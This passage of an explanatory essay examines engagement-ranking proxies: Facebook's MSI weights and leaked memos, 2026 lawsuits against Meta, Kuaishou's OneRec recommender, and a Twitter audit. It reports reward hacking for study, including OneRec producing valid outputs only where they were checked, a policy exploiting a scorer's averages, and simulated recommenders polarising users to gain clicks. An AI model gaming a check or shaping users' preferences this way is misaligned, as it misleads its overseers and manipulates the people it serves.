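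The company also drew on experiments in which it gave some posts slightly more likes or comments than usual. It used the results to predict how many more posts people would write if they received more feedback. These experiments are a sensible way to learn what gets people to post, which was the company's problem, but they don't measure what people find meaningful. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told Metz that the survey work seemed limited, because the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

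Facebook says it ran three tests of the scale on some of its users before launch. Small tests like these could not show how publishers and political parties would adapt once the change reached everyone.

The ranking also included a term that staff called "downstream MSI", which raised a post if Facebook predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. The exact formula is not public, but an example with invented numbers and no relationship multipliers shows the effect such a term can have.

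Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of writing a significant comment on a friend's news, and nobody would reshare the post. It scores 0.10 × 30 = 3. The same viewer has a 2% chance of writing a significant comment on a political rumour and a 2% chance of resharing it without text, which adds up to (0.02 × 30) + (0.02 × 5) = 0.7. But each reshare would lead to ten significant comments by other people, so the downstream term adds 0.02 × 10 × 30 = 6. The rumour scores 6.7 and ranks first, even though the viewer is five times as likely to comment on the friend's news.

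### What employees found

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. The change also had benefits. According to one memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. Hagey and Horwitz report that the harm from giving comments and reshares extra weight exceeded these benefits.

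That autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One of BuzzFeed's successes was a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which received 16,000 comments, many of them arguing about race. If all of these counted as significant comments, they carried the same weight as 480,000 likes from the same people. Peretti had an interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

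A Facebook researcher then compared the comments on links to BuzzFeed with the clicks on them. Links with more negative comments got more clicks, and the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. This correlation doesn't show that the ranking caused the pattern, because upsetting news may attract both clicks and angry comments on any website. The researcher worried that some publishers would exploit the pattern in ways that were bad for their readers.

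Political parties told Facebook that they had already adapted to the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative as a result. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. The parties had a motive to blame Facebook for their own negative posts, and none had a control group. An outside firm, Constella Intelligence, found that the proportion of insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in 15 months. But that period began before the ranking change, during the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, which may explain much of the increase.

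The angry reaction has attracted the most attention. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that in 2017 Facebook began counting each of its five new reaction emojis as five likes. An employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." In 2019 data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content.

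Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Post's headline singled out anger although all five emojis had the same weight. The click counts support this objection. According to a 2020 document, people clicked the angry emoji 429 million times a week and the "love" emoji 11 billion times. At five points per click, anger would have contributed about 2 billion points a week and love 55 billion. Anger was therefore a small part of the total and mattered mainly because it was concentrated on harmful posts.

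In 2019 a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a small number scored as much as a billion. Facebook usually penalized a suspect post by halving its score, which left a post with a billion points still scoring more than enough to reach the top of the feed. One employee commented, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

These scores have a very heavy tail. Nobody measured how much of it was error, but it is hard to believe any post was worth a million average ones. Hand-set weights may have contributed. Facebook let the weight for live video go as high as 600 to encourage its use, and according to an internal document, this helped some low-quality videos spread extremely fast.

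### What management changed and what it refused

In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of each emoji reaction from five likes to four. In 2019 staff proposed giving less weight to "angry", "wow" and "haha", which were more common on toxic posts. Management dropped the worldwide version of this plan at the last minute, and an employee later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won. Some colleagues had defended anger as a core human emotion that protest movements against corrupt governments might need.

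In 2020 Facebook lowered the weight of every emoji reaction to 1.5 likes. That September it cut the weight of "anger" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. A planning document shows that staff had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before. Facebook had apparently tolerated the extra misinformation for years without gaining any activity from it. But the effect of the angry reaction alone is uncertain, because Facebook changed other weights at about the same time and stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed. Merrill and Oremus do not say whether the finding came from a randomised comparison.

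Downstream MSI had better evidence against it and met more resistance. Early tests showed that reducing it for political and health posts helped limit the spread of false content, and Facebook made this change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. She wrote to colleagues that Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook would therefore have judged a correction to the MSI metric partly by whether it lowered that same metric.

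In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed their benefits.

### Meta's reply

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that research showed some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Another spokesperson told Metz that MSI wasn't a "sea change", since the feed had already used likes, comments and shares. Backstrom accepted that people would exploit any optimisation and said that Facebook had a team to deal with that.

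Stone's point counts against blaming MSI for polarisation in general. The tests on downstream MSI support a narrower claim, that one part of the ranking made people see more false content. That claim can be true even if partisan divisions are much older than Facebook.

Meta also accused prosecutors of cherry-picking evidence during a 2026 trial in New Mexico, according to The Marietta Times' *Trial to decide whether Meta misled users winding down* (2026). The same concern applies to leaked documents. Employees are more likely to write memos when they see a problem, so a collection of memos probably makes a company look worse than it is. Missing documents might also explain why management rejected a proposal, but they are less likely to change the record of which weights Facebook used and when it changed them.

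### Who could see the failure

Employees had surveys, logs, experiments, and complaints from publishers and parties, and they noticed the problem within months. Outsiders had only partial information. The traffic-measurement company Comscore measured a 46% fall in Breitbart's traffic and a 12% fall in ABC News's in the first half of 2018, but these figures didn't show whether angry posts were gaining reach. In 2017, Facebook had told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes", when they counted five times as much.

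Haugen's lawyers gave redacted copies of the documents to Congress, and a group of 17 news organisations obtained them. By then MSI was more than three and a half years old, and the angry reaction had had zero weight in the ranking for a year. Reporters could describe the experiments, but nobody outside Facebook could rerun them or check whether the current feed still had the same faults.

### The 2026 verdicts

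Lawsuits can also reveal internal documents, because a court can order a company to hand them over. In March 2026, two US juries found against Meta over harm to young users. Those cases were mostly about Instagram and the design of the apps rather than the MSI ranking.

On 24 March a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating New Mexico's consumer protection law. Jurors agreed that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience, according to PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*. According to MLex, the state's lawyers contrasted Meta's public assurances about teenagers' safety with its own research, much of which it had kept secret. They also argued that Instagram's recommendation algorithm exposed young users to harm.

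New Mexico had asked for about $2 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *As L.A. jury deliberates, another social media lawsuit ends in $375 million* (2026) reported that Meta said it would appeal. *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026) reports that, after a second phase, a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and introduce protections for teenagers in the state.

The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta filed a notice of appeal in July (Los Angeles Times, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).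 Google said YouTube would appeal too. Meta maintains that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app."

US law protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. KGM's lawyers therefore focused on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which loads new posts as the user scrolls. Meta and YouTube objected repeatedly when questions came close to user content. A trial under these rules is a poor way to find out which posts a ranking favours, because the plaintiff has good reason to avoid discussing content.

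A second New Mexico jury found against Meta in September 2026, in a case that began after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested Facebook users' data. The jury judged 26 of 29 company statements misleading, including some about hate speech and misinformation. *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that a judge set the penalty at $25 billion in October and that Meta plans to appeal. *Facebook's Notes System Better Handles Misinfo, Exec Says* (Salvatore, 2026) reported that lawyers at the trial questioned an executive about an email in which Zuckerberg supposedly considered "tricking" users into posting publicly. It is hard to tell what he meant without the rest of the email.

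### A proxy that escaped, or a target that Meta met

If MSI's goal was the one Zuckerberg announced, the ranking is a clear case of specification gaming. Facebook wanted warmer contact between friends, and nobody at the company seems to have wanted Polish politics to become nastier. But the ranking rewarded comments, and publishers and political parties supplied material that made people argue.

MSI did fairly well at first on the less public goal. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz say that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz, citing an internal note, says that people spent more time looking at their News Feeds. Both could be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook. By early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that MSI no longer helped to increase visits.

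The company also responded faster to some failures than to others. In April 2018 it found that MSI was reducing the number of people using Facebook on Android phones in India. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it used a mixture of MSI and recommended video. Employees who found that MSI spread false content waited until 2020 for a partial fix. This suggests that Facebook treated lost users as a failure of the measure and misinformation more as a side effect. Facebook had made a mistake at first, but by then it had at least partly decided to accept the known harms.

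The lawsuits over young users accuse Meta of wanting teenagers to spend more time on its apps and designing features to keep them there. If so, the features did what Meta intended rather than exploiting a flawed proxy for its goal. Time spent had certainly been a target, since Mosseri told CNN in 2018 that Facebook was "slightly overvaluing" it. In a federal trial in August 2026, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*).

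Neither March verdict settles whether Meta intended the harm. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so a company can be negligent about a result it never wanted. The New Mexico verdict depended largely on what Meta told the public and whether it took advantage of children. An internal target for minutes per teenager would show that Meta wanted teenagers' time, but proving that it intended the harm would still require evidence about whether it knew of the harm and what it did next. Intent matters for the remedy, because a better measure of well-being won't help if the company prefers to maximise time.

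### Why trials end early

Leaks and trials have produced evidence that no outside test could have, including the ranking weights, the results of internal experiments and the reasons managers gave for refusing changes. But leaks are unpredictable, and lawsuits take years. New Mexico filed its data case in 2021 and its child-safety case in 2023. Each side also chooses its exhibits to win the case, so questions that neither side needs answered may never come up.

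Companies can also pay to end a trial before all the evidence comes out. The federal trial in which Béjar testified stopped after about a week, when Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle with 48 states. Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states* reported that Zuckerberg had been expected to testify. In October Meta settled with two more young plaintiffs shortly before they could put their case to a Los Angeles jury, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). About 9,800 personal injury cases against the four largest social media companies remain, as Morris writes in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, so more documents may emerge.

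Meta's settlement with the states replaces occasional disclosure with regular measurement, but only for the technology that estimates users' ages. It provides for outside audits, with numerical goals for how often the technology may mistake a minor for an adult. Béjar praised this part, but he told reporters that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm" and that he wanted the company to address what it recommends to teenagers. The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026) adds that teenagers will get a chronological feed only if they choose it.

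## Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning: reward hacking in the strict sense

Facebook's staff set the weights in their ranking by hand, so they could find and lower a weight that caused trouble. Some newer recommenders learn what to show by reinforcement learning. Only these systems can reward hack in the strict sense, because their training searches for whatever raises the reward, including ways to exploit mistakes in it. The Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou runs such a recommender, OneRec, and its engineers reported in 2025 that they had seen some reward hacking.

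### Trial and error in a feed

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe the usual set-up. The state is what the system knows about a user, mainly how the user responded to recent recommendations. The action is the item or set of items it recommends next. The reward is a number calculated from the response, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Training adjusts the policy, the rule for choosing actions, to raise the expected total

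r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current recommendation, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of later rewards. If γ is 0, only the reward for the current recommendation counts.

A feed that ranks by predicted clicks can correct some of its own errors. Suppose its model overrates videos with loud music. The feed shows too many of them, users skip them, and the next round of training lowers the model's predictions for them. A fixed reward model isn't updated when users skip videos. If it overrates loud music, a policy trained against it gets more reward by recommending loud music, and further training makes the problem worse.

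YouTube was an early user of reinforcement learning, and Google researchers reported live tests there in 2019. Kasirzadeh and Evans say Facebook had also begun to use it.

### How Kuaishou trained OneRec

Kuaishou's older recommender passed videos through several stages, each with its own models, and engineers had to balance hundreds of goals. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes its replacement, a single model that recommends a video by generating the video's three-token code, much as a language model generates text. The model first learns from logs to predict which video comes next for each user. The logs contain only videos that the old system showed, so a model trained on them alone mostly learns to imitate that system.

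Reinforcement learning is meant to get past this limit. The reward model, P-Score, combines predictions of clicks, likes, long views and other actions into one number for each user-video pair. It replaced a hand-weighted sum, although engineers still adjust how much each kind of action counts when they train it.

Kuaishou could afford to generate fresh samples for only 1% of users. For each of them the model generates 512 videos and P-Score rates every one, without anyone having to watch them. Training then compares the videos generated for the same user:

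advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose there are only four videos, with rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.15, so the advantages are about −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Training makes the fourth video more likely and the others less likely. If P-Score rated the fourth video highly by mistake, the model learns to repeat the mistake.

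### The hacking that Kuaishou's engineers saw

The engineers noticed reward hacking while testing which model should generate the practice recommendations. To keep these tests simple, they replaced P-Score with a single reward, the predicted probability that the user would view the video. When they switched from a fixed model to the one in training, the average reward rose by 5.61%. But the gain in time spent in the app over the old recommender rose only from 1.51% to 1.56%. They blamed a poor definition of the reward, which they said led to "slight reward hacking".

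This test is a borderline case because the outcome barely improved but did not get worse. Another of their tests comes closer to the definition. When the model chose from 512 candidates, reinforcement learning raised the reward by 2.05% and lowered watch time by 0.41%. However, time in the app rose by 0.09%, and the fall in watch time may be noise, since the engineers give no margin of error for it.

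A clearer example involves the video codes. Reinforcement learning made the model worse at writing them, until more than half of its codes matched no video. The engineers added a reward for valid codes, but at first they applied it only to the five most probable of the model's 128 outputs. The validity of those five soon reached 100%, while validity across all 128 rose for a while and then fell. The model had apparently learned to write valid codes only where it would be rewarded. When the engineers picked five outputs at random instead, validity across all 128 rose to 95% and stayed there. This hack had little to do with users' tastes, but it shows how training exploits a predictable check.

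Without separate filters, OneRec also recommended many more videos from "viral content farms", accounts that mostly repost and clip other people's material. P-Score evidently gave these videos high scores, although Kuaishou thought they might harm the platform. The engineers set a maximum share for these videos and multiplied their reward by a factor below 1 whenever the share went over it. This cut the videos' exposure by 9.59% without a noticeable loss of viewing time. Kuaishou did not publish the maximum share or the factor, so outsiders can't check whether the feed stays within the limit.

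### From a reward model to playing time

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, published later in 2025, describes the old reward model as "susceptible to reward hacking" but does not measure any new instance. Kuaishou's engineers also wanted to learn from more than 1% of users. By then OneRec was serving a quarter of all requests, so they had plenty of real responses to its recommendations. The new version takes its reward directly from these responses.

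The new reward depends mainly on how long a user plays a video. Raw playing time would favour long videos, so the engineers compare each video with others of similar length in the same user's history:

score = (similar videos played for no longer than this one) / (all similar videos)

If a user plays a one-minute video for 40 seconds, and played 17 of 20 earlier videos of similar length for 40 seconds or less, the video's score is 17/20 = 0.85. Videos that score in the top quarter of a training batch count as +1. Videos the user marks "dislike" count as −1, and training ignores everything else.

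This makes padding a video less advantageous than it is under YouTube's valued watch time, but padding can still help. The engineers group videos by length, using wider ranges for longer videos. If a range ran from 64 to 128 seconds, a creator could still gain by making a video 120 seconds long instead of 70, because it would compete with shorter videos that cannot be played for as long.

The table shows the results of Kuaishou's live tests on its main app and on Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app. The last two rows compare the old and new rewards in the same new model design, so they are the best indication of the effect of changing the reward.

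| Version tested | Compared with | Time in app, main | Time in app, Lite | Comments, main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 alone | Old recommender | +0.01% | +0.06% | −1.56% |
| Version 1, with the reward model also selecting what to show | Old recommender | +0.54% | +1.24% | +5.27% |
| Version 2 as launched | Version 1 | +0.467% | +0.741% | +5.39% |
| Version 2 design, reward model | Version 1 | +0.269% | +0.163% | +15.47% |
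| Version 2 design, user feedback | Version 1 | +0.299% | +0.213% | +0.94% |

These effects are small. For someone who spends two hours a day in the app, 0.54% is 39 seconds. Kuaishou has so many users that it regards a change of 0.1% as statistically significant. Most of the first version's gain came from using the reward model to pick among the generated videos before users saw them. The reward model therefore influenced the feed twice, first in training the recommender and then in selecting from its output.

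Changing the reward added only 0.03 percentage points of app time on the main app and 0.05 on Lite, both well below the 0.1% threshold. The engineers had tested the feedback version earlier, with what they describe as the same settings, and measured gains of 0.227% and 0.353%. The two tests of that version differ by more than the old and new rewards do. The version with the reward model also gained far more comments, likes and shares from real users, which would be odd if the policy had been exploiting serious errors in the reward model. Version 2's headline gains come more from its new design than from the change of reward, and probably also from the larger model and longer viewing histories that Kuaishou used at launch.

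### "Real user preferences"

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* justifies the new reward by claiming that feedback signals "directly reflect real user preferences" and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. Rewarding actual playing time does prevent the policy from exploiting a reward model's errors in predicting it. But the policy can still gain reward by recommending videos that people play without benefiting from them, just as misleading thumbnails on YouTube drew real clicks.

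The score is also weak because it compares people only with themselves. Someone who regrets every evening spent in the app still plays some videos for longer than others, and the longest-played ones earn high scores. The dislike button helps only if the person presses it. The audit of Twitter found that behaviour and stated preference can diverge, and Kuaishou's tests measure only behaviour, such as minutes, return visits, likes and comments. The engineers chose playing time partly because it correlates closely with the company's goals, which are time in the app and return visits over seven days.

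Version 2 also had a side effect that was hard to see in the main test, because it handled only about a quarter of the requests even within the group that received it. When Kuaishou let it handle every request for a separate 1% of traffic, comments rose by 29% on the main app, but views of newly posted videos fell by 45% there and by 37% on Lite. "Cluster density", presumably a measure of how alike the recommended videos are, rose by 12% on the main app and 8% on Lite. The engineers call these trends concerning. They were using only the feedback reward, so removing the reward model evidently did not prevent the feed from narrowing, whatever the cause.

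### A scorer with varied tastes and a policy without them

*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) isolates one way reinforcement learning can narrow recommendations. The researchers trained a small language model to recommend products, using a reward from a collaborative-filtering model, which predicts a person's choices based on those of people with similar histories. They froze the collaborative-filtering model before reinforcement learning began, so it could not change in response to the language model.

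The data came from Amazon reviews of beauty and sports products. The language model first learned to predict the next product in people's histories, and was then trained for 400 steps with reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues measured variety by counting how many different products were ranked first in the recommendations for nearly 16,000 test users in the beauty data and 20,000 in the sports data. They measured accuracy by checking how often the product a person chose next was among the top ten recommendations.

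| Reward used in training | Different first products, beauty | Different first products, sports | Accuracy, beauty | Accuracy, sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 1,317 | 840 | 8.51% | 4.73% |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 840 | 8.49% | 4.76% |
| Rules that reward correct answers | 1,659 | 788 | 8.76% | 4.95% |
| Scorer's full score | 837 | 169 | 8.43% | 4.18% |
| Each product's average score | 32 | 15 | 3.18% | 3.06% |
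| Full score minus the average | 1,830 | 699 | 8.13% | 4.33% |

Training on the full score cut variety by 36% for beauty products and by 80% for sports products. The scorer's own rankings were more varied. When Li and colleagues used it to rank the products directly, it put 3,407 different beauty products and 1,356 sports products first.

The controls show that reinforcement learning alone does not cause the collapse. Random rewards left variety almost unchanged. The rule-based reward also left it almost unchanged for sports products, and increased it for beauty products. The rule-based comparison is weaker evidence, because that version learned at a faster rate.

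Li and colleagues then split each score into the product's average score across all users and the user's difference from that average. Suppose a popular shampoo averages 5.0 and scores 5.1 for a particular user, while a specialist one averages 2.0 and scores 3.5. The popular shampoo has the higher full score. Once the averages are subtracted, the specialist shampoo ranks higher, with 1.5 against 0.1, because it suits this user unusually well.

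The policy seems to have exploited the average. A product that scores well with nearly everyone earns a good reward for almost any user, so training pushes the policy towards recommending the same products to everyone. When Li and colleagues rewarded only the average, almost all variety disappeared. Removing the average from the full score more than doubled variety for beauty products and quadrupled it for sports products. Doubling the average's contribution cut the number of different beauty products to 358, which makes a coincidence unlikely. However, these tests do not show how much of the original collapse the average caused.

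Overall accuracy in the beauty data fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point, a drop that is easy to miss, but the loss was concentrated among users who wanted less popular products. For users whose next product was of middling popularity, accuracy fell from 3.46% to 3.15% for beauty and from 1.23% to 0.54% for sports.

But subtracting the average lowered accuracy for beauty products to 8.13%. A second correction, which also rescales the scores so that products with widely varying scores don't dominate, raised the number of different sports products to 1,652 and accuracy to 4.64%. The corrections also worked with three other scorers and two other language models. However, these tests used old data and small models, and nobody saw the recommendations. They show how a collapse can happen, but don't establish that one happened at Kuaishou for the same reason.

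### Changing the user instead of the recommendation

So far the policy has gained by finding errors or shortcuts in the reward. A policy that counts future rewards can also gain by changing what the user will respond to later.

Suppose a user has a 50% chance of clicking on a moderate political article at every visit. An inflammatory article has only a 40% chance today, but reading it makes the user angrier about the subject, and similar articles then have a 70% chance at every later visit. Over ten visits, the moderate articles produce 5 expected clicks and the inflammatory ones produce 0.4 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.7. A policy with γ = 0 picks the moderate article because it is more likely to get a click today. If the visits continue indefinitely, any γ above one third makes the inflammatory article the better choice. The policy can learn this without a concept of anger, as long as its data show that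 the inflammatory sequence gets more clicks.

OneRec's reward scores each video separately, so training creates little direct incentive to shape a user's future tastes. But its engineers regard this as a limitation and want a later version to optimise long-term value directly. YouTube already says it aims for long-term satisfaction. Better long-run targets are a natural way to discourage clickbait, but they also strengthen a recommender's incentive to change users' tastes.

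Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that even a short-sighted recommender can end up exploiting the changes it causes in its audience. They simulated a news site with several types of user. They assumed that seeing an article at the top of the page always increases a user's interest in its topic, and that how often users visit depends on how much the top article interests them. The recommender was a small neural network that learned only to predict the next click.

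Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs 20 copies of the recommender side by side. Every ten steps, it replaces the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate and slightly varies their settings. Predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and typically ended up as a single type. A copy could score as a better predictor because its users had become easier to predict, and so avoid being replaced.

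Krueger and colleagues stress that they designed the simulation so that users change. They found that the selection process amplified this change, although nobody had altered the stated goal. The effect appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. A company performs a similar selection by hand when it tests several versions of its feed and keeps the one with the most viewing, though a week-long test would favor only changes in users that increase viewing within that week.

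Setting γ to 0 isn't a complete defence either. Krueger and colleagues built a simple test in which one action loses half a point immediately and gains a full point at the next step. A learner that maximises only immediate reward should avoid it. But a standard algorithm with γ = 0 kept choosing it in three of five runs, because the action tended to coincide with the reward from having chosen it at the previous step.

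Kasirzadeh and Evans studied recommenders that plan ahead. They describe a problem they call "user tampering", which arises because a recommendation can change opinions that the system never observes but that affect later clicks. In their simulation of political content, a common learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, so that later recommendations matching the new opinions would succeed more reliably. This result depends on recommendations changing the simulated users' opinions. If real opinions are harder to change, or change less predictably, the strategy gains less.

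### Remedies for induced preference change

Krueger and colleagues tried moving each copy of the recommender to a different group of users at every step, so that if one copy changes its users, the next copy gets the benefit. This worked in their simple tests but not in the simulated news site, and they do not offer it as a solution for real feeds.

Carroll and colleagues instead try to predict the change before launch. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), they train a model on past interactions to predict how preferences respond to recommendations, and use it to estimate what a new policy would do to users. They define "safe shifts" relative to a baseline, such as users' initial preferences, and penalise policies that move people further from it. In simulation, the penalised recommenders stayed much closer to the baseline.

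Nobody can observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues propose to judge their model by whether it predicts behaviour, but a model might predict clicks well and still be wrong about what people want. Choosing a baseline also means judging which changes are acceptable. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, point out that a penalty for any departure from a baseline gives the system a reason to stop people from developing new interests, so it might never show chess to a user who would have taken it up.

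They prefer a path-specific objective, which rewards the policy for the response it would have got from a user whose preferences it had not influenced. In the political example, the inflammatory article would earn its 40% today but no credit for making the reader angrier. The policy would have no incentive to cause or prevent that change. It could still create an echo chamber by accident. Computing the reward also requires a causal model of how each user's preferences form, which nobody has for a real platform.

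The evidence for induced preference change in these studies comes entirely from simulated users. Kuaishou's live tests did not measure it, and Ward and colleagues consider it unclear whether current recommenders are manipulative. To test for induced preference change, a company could randomly assign users to two different feeds for several months, then give both groups the same feed and check whether their choices still differed. Differences in what they watched during those months would not show that their preferences had changed, because the feeds offered them different things.

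### What shows on the screen

An outsider could detect shrinking variety with the measure Li and colleagues used. If auditors record the first video shown to each of 1,000 accounts and find 600 different videos in March but 300 in June, variety has halved, at least for those accounts. The number of accounts has to stay the same, because more accounts will usually be shown more videos. A big news event could also produce the same fall for a few days. Auditors can also record the age and view count of recommended videos, which might reveal that new videos are losing exposure, as they did at Kuaishou.

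Outsiders can also survey the same people every few months, asking whether they are glad of the time they spent. Falling satisfaction together with rising screen time would be a warning sign. But screen time is at best a proxy for the reward, which may be an internal score that outsiders can't see. The comparison that exposed reward hacking at Kuaishou required both the training records and a live experiment. It showed that the reward rose by 5.61% while app time stayed almost flat.

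Finding the cause takes even more access. Li and colleagues could identify what their policy exploited because they had the scorer, could split its score into parts, and could retrain the policy on each part. An auditor who sees only that thousands of people are getting the same few videos cannot tell whether the cause is a flawed reward or a deliberate decision to promote those videos.

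## Twitter: an outside test of engagement ranking against what users say they want

An auditor can record what a feed shows without knowing whether people want to see it. In February 2023, Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues asked Twitter users directly. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* compares the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose for 806 people with the newest tweets from accounts those people followed. The ranking favoured angry and partisan tweets. Users slightly preferred its choices overall, but they liked the political tweets it chose less than those in the chronological feed.

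### One account, two timelines

Earlier studies had found that emotional tweets attract more likes and shares, but this may only mean that people follow emotional accounts. Comparison with a chronological timeline largely rules out that explanation, because that timeline draws on the accounts each person chose to follow. But people might still want the angriest tweets from those accounts and have no other way to get them, so the researchers also asked people about each tweet.

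The researchers recruited participants through CloudResearch Connect, a website that pays people to do online tasks. Participants had to be adults in the United States who used the Chrome browser, visited Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that copied the top of their ranked timeline and covered the page while copying. At the same time, the researchers requested the newest tweets from the accounts each participant followed through Twitter's API, an interface that lets outside programs request data. They left out advertisements and private tweets.

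A survey then showed participants the first ten tweets from each timeline, mixed together in random order. On average, two or three of the ten were in both timelines. Participants rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side and whether it changed how they felt about people on the left and right. Finally, they answered "yes", "no" or "indifferent" when asked whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

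The survey took about half an hour and paid $10. People could take part once in each of four periods. The final data contain 1,730 sets of answers, fewer than the planned 2,000 because the researchers ran out of money. They had pre-registered the study by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

Pandey and Milli point out that the study required no collaboration with Twitter. Its data and code are public. But the study depended on Twitter's API, which the company could have closed.

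### Anger and the other side

The audit reports its effects in standard deviations, where 1 is about the typical gap between one person's chronological timeline and the average one. Authors in the ranked timeline expressed more anger (0.47), anxiety (0.23) and sadness (0.22), but no more happiness.

The effect on anger was larger among political tweets, at 0.75. Participants saw at least slight anger in 62% of the political tweets in the ranked timeline and 52% of those in the chronological one. They saw hostility towards the other side in 44% of the ranked political tweets and 37% of the chronological ones. The researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, and its labels showed the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend only on participants' judgments of other people's emotions.

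Readers felt angrier after reading the ranked tweets (0.27), but also slightly happier (0.12). Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that companies test whether a feed brings users back.

The ranked tweets also left people feeling worse about their political opponents (−0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08). In the ranked timeline, 38% of political tweets worsened a reader's view of the other side, compared with 34% in the chronological timeline. These are immediate reactions to single tweets and may fade. Experiments during the 2020 US election found that Meta's ranking had no significant effect on hostility between the parties, but a later experiment on X found that the ranked feed moved political opinions to the right (Dolan, 2026, *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*).

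### Wanted and unwanted tweets

The table shows how participants answered when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like the one in front of them.

| Answer | All tweets, chronological | All tweets, ranked | Political tweets, chronological | Political tweets, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 62.6% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Indifferent | 24.0% | 21.9% | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| No | 13.4% | 13.3% | 16.2% | 22.0% |

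For tweets in general, the engagement ranking did better than chronological order by only 0.06 standard deviations, a small gain for a system that predicted ten kinds of engagement for every tweet. For political tweets it did worse by 0.18 standard deviations, which amounts to one extra unwanted tweet in every 17. Participants still wanted more than half of the political tweets the ranking chose, so the finding that users "do not prefer" them means only that they preferred the chronological selection.

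Satisfaction rose overall but fell for political tweets, so the ranking must have raised it for other tweets. Judging by the published averages, political tweets made up roughly a quarter of both timelines. A company that tracked only overall satisfaction would have seen a small improvement and missed the decline for political tweets.

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked timeline than the chronological one. So for politics, ranking increased engagement but lowered the value users placed on the tweets. If the goal is to show people political tweets they say they want, this fits the definition of specification gaming.

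### A timeline built from the answers

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third timeline. They gave each tweet a score of 1 if the participant wanted it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then took the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. Because each participant had rated about 18 different tweets and wanted about 11 of them on average, the new timeline was mostly a random selection of wanted tweets.

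The fourth column of the next table shows a variant that also subtracts half a point from tweets hostile to the other side. All effects are in standard deviations relative to the chronological timeline.

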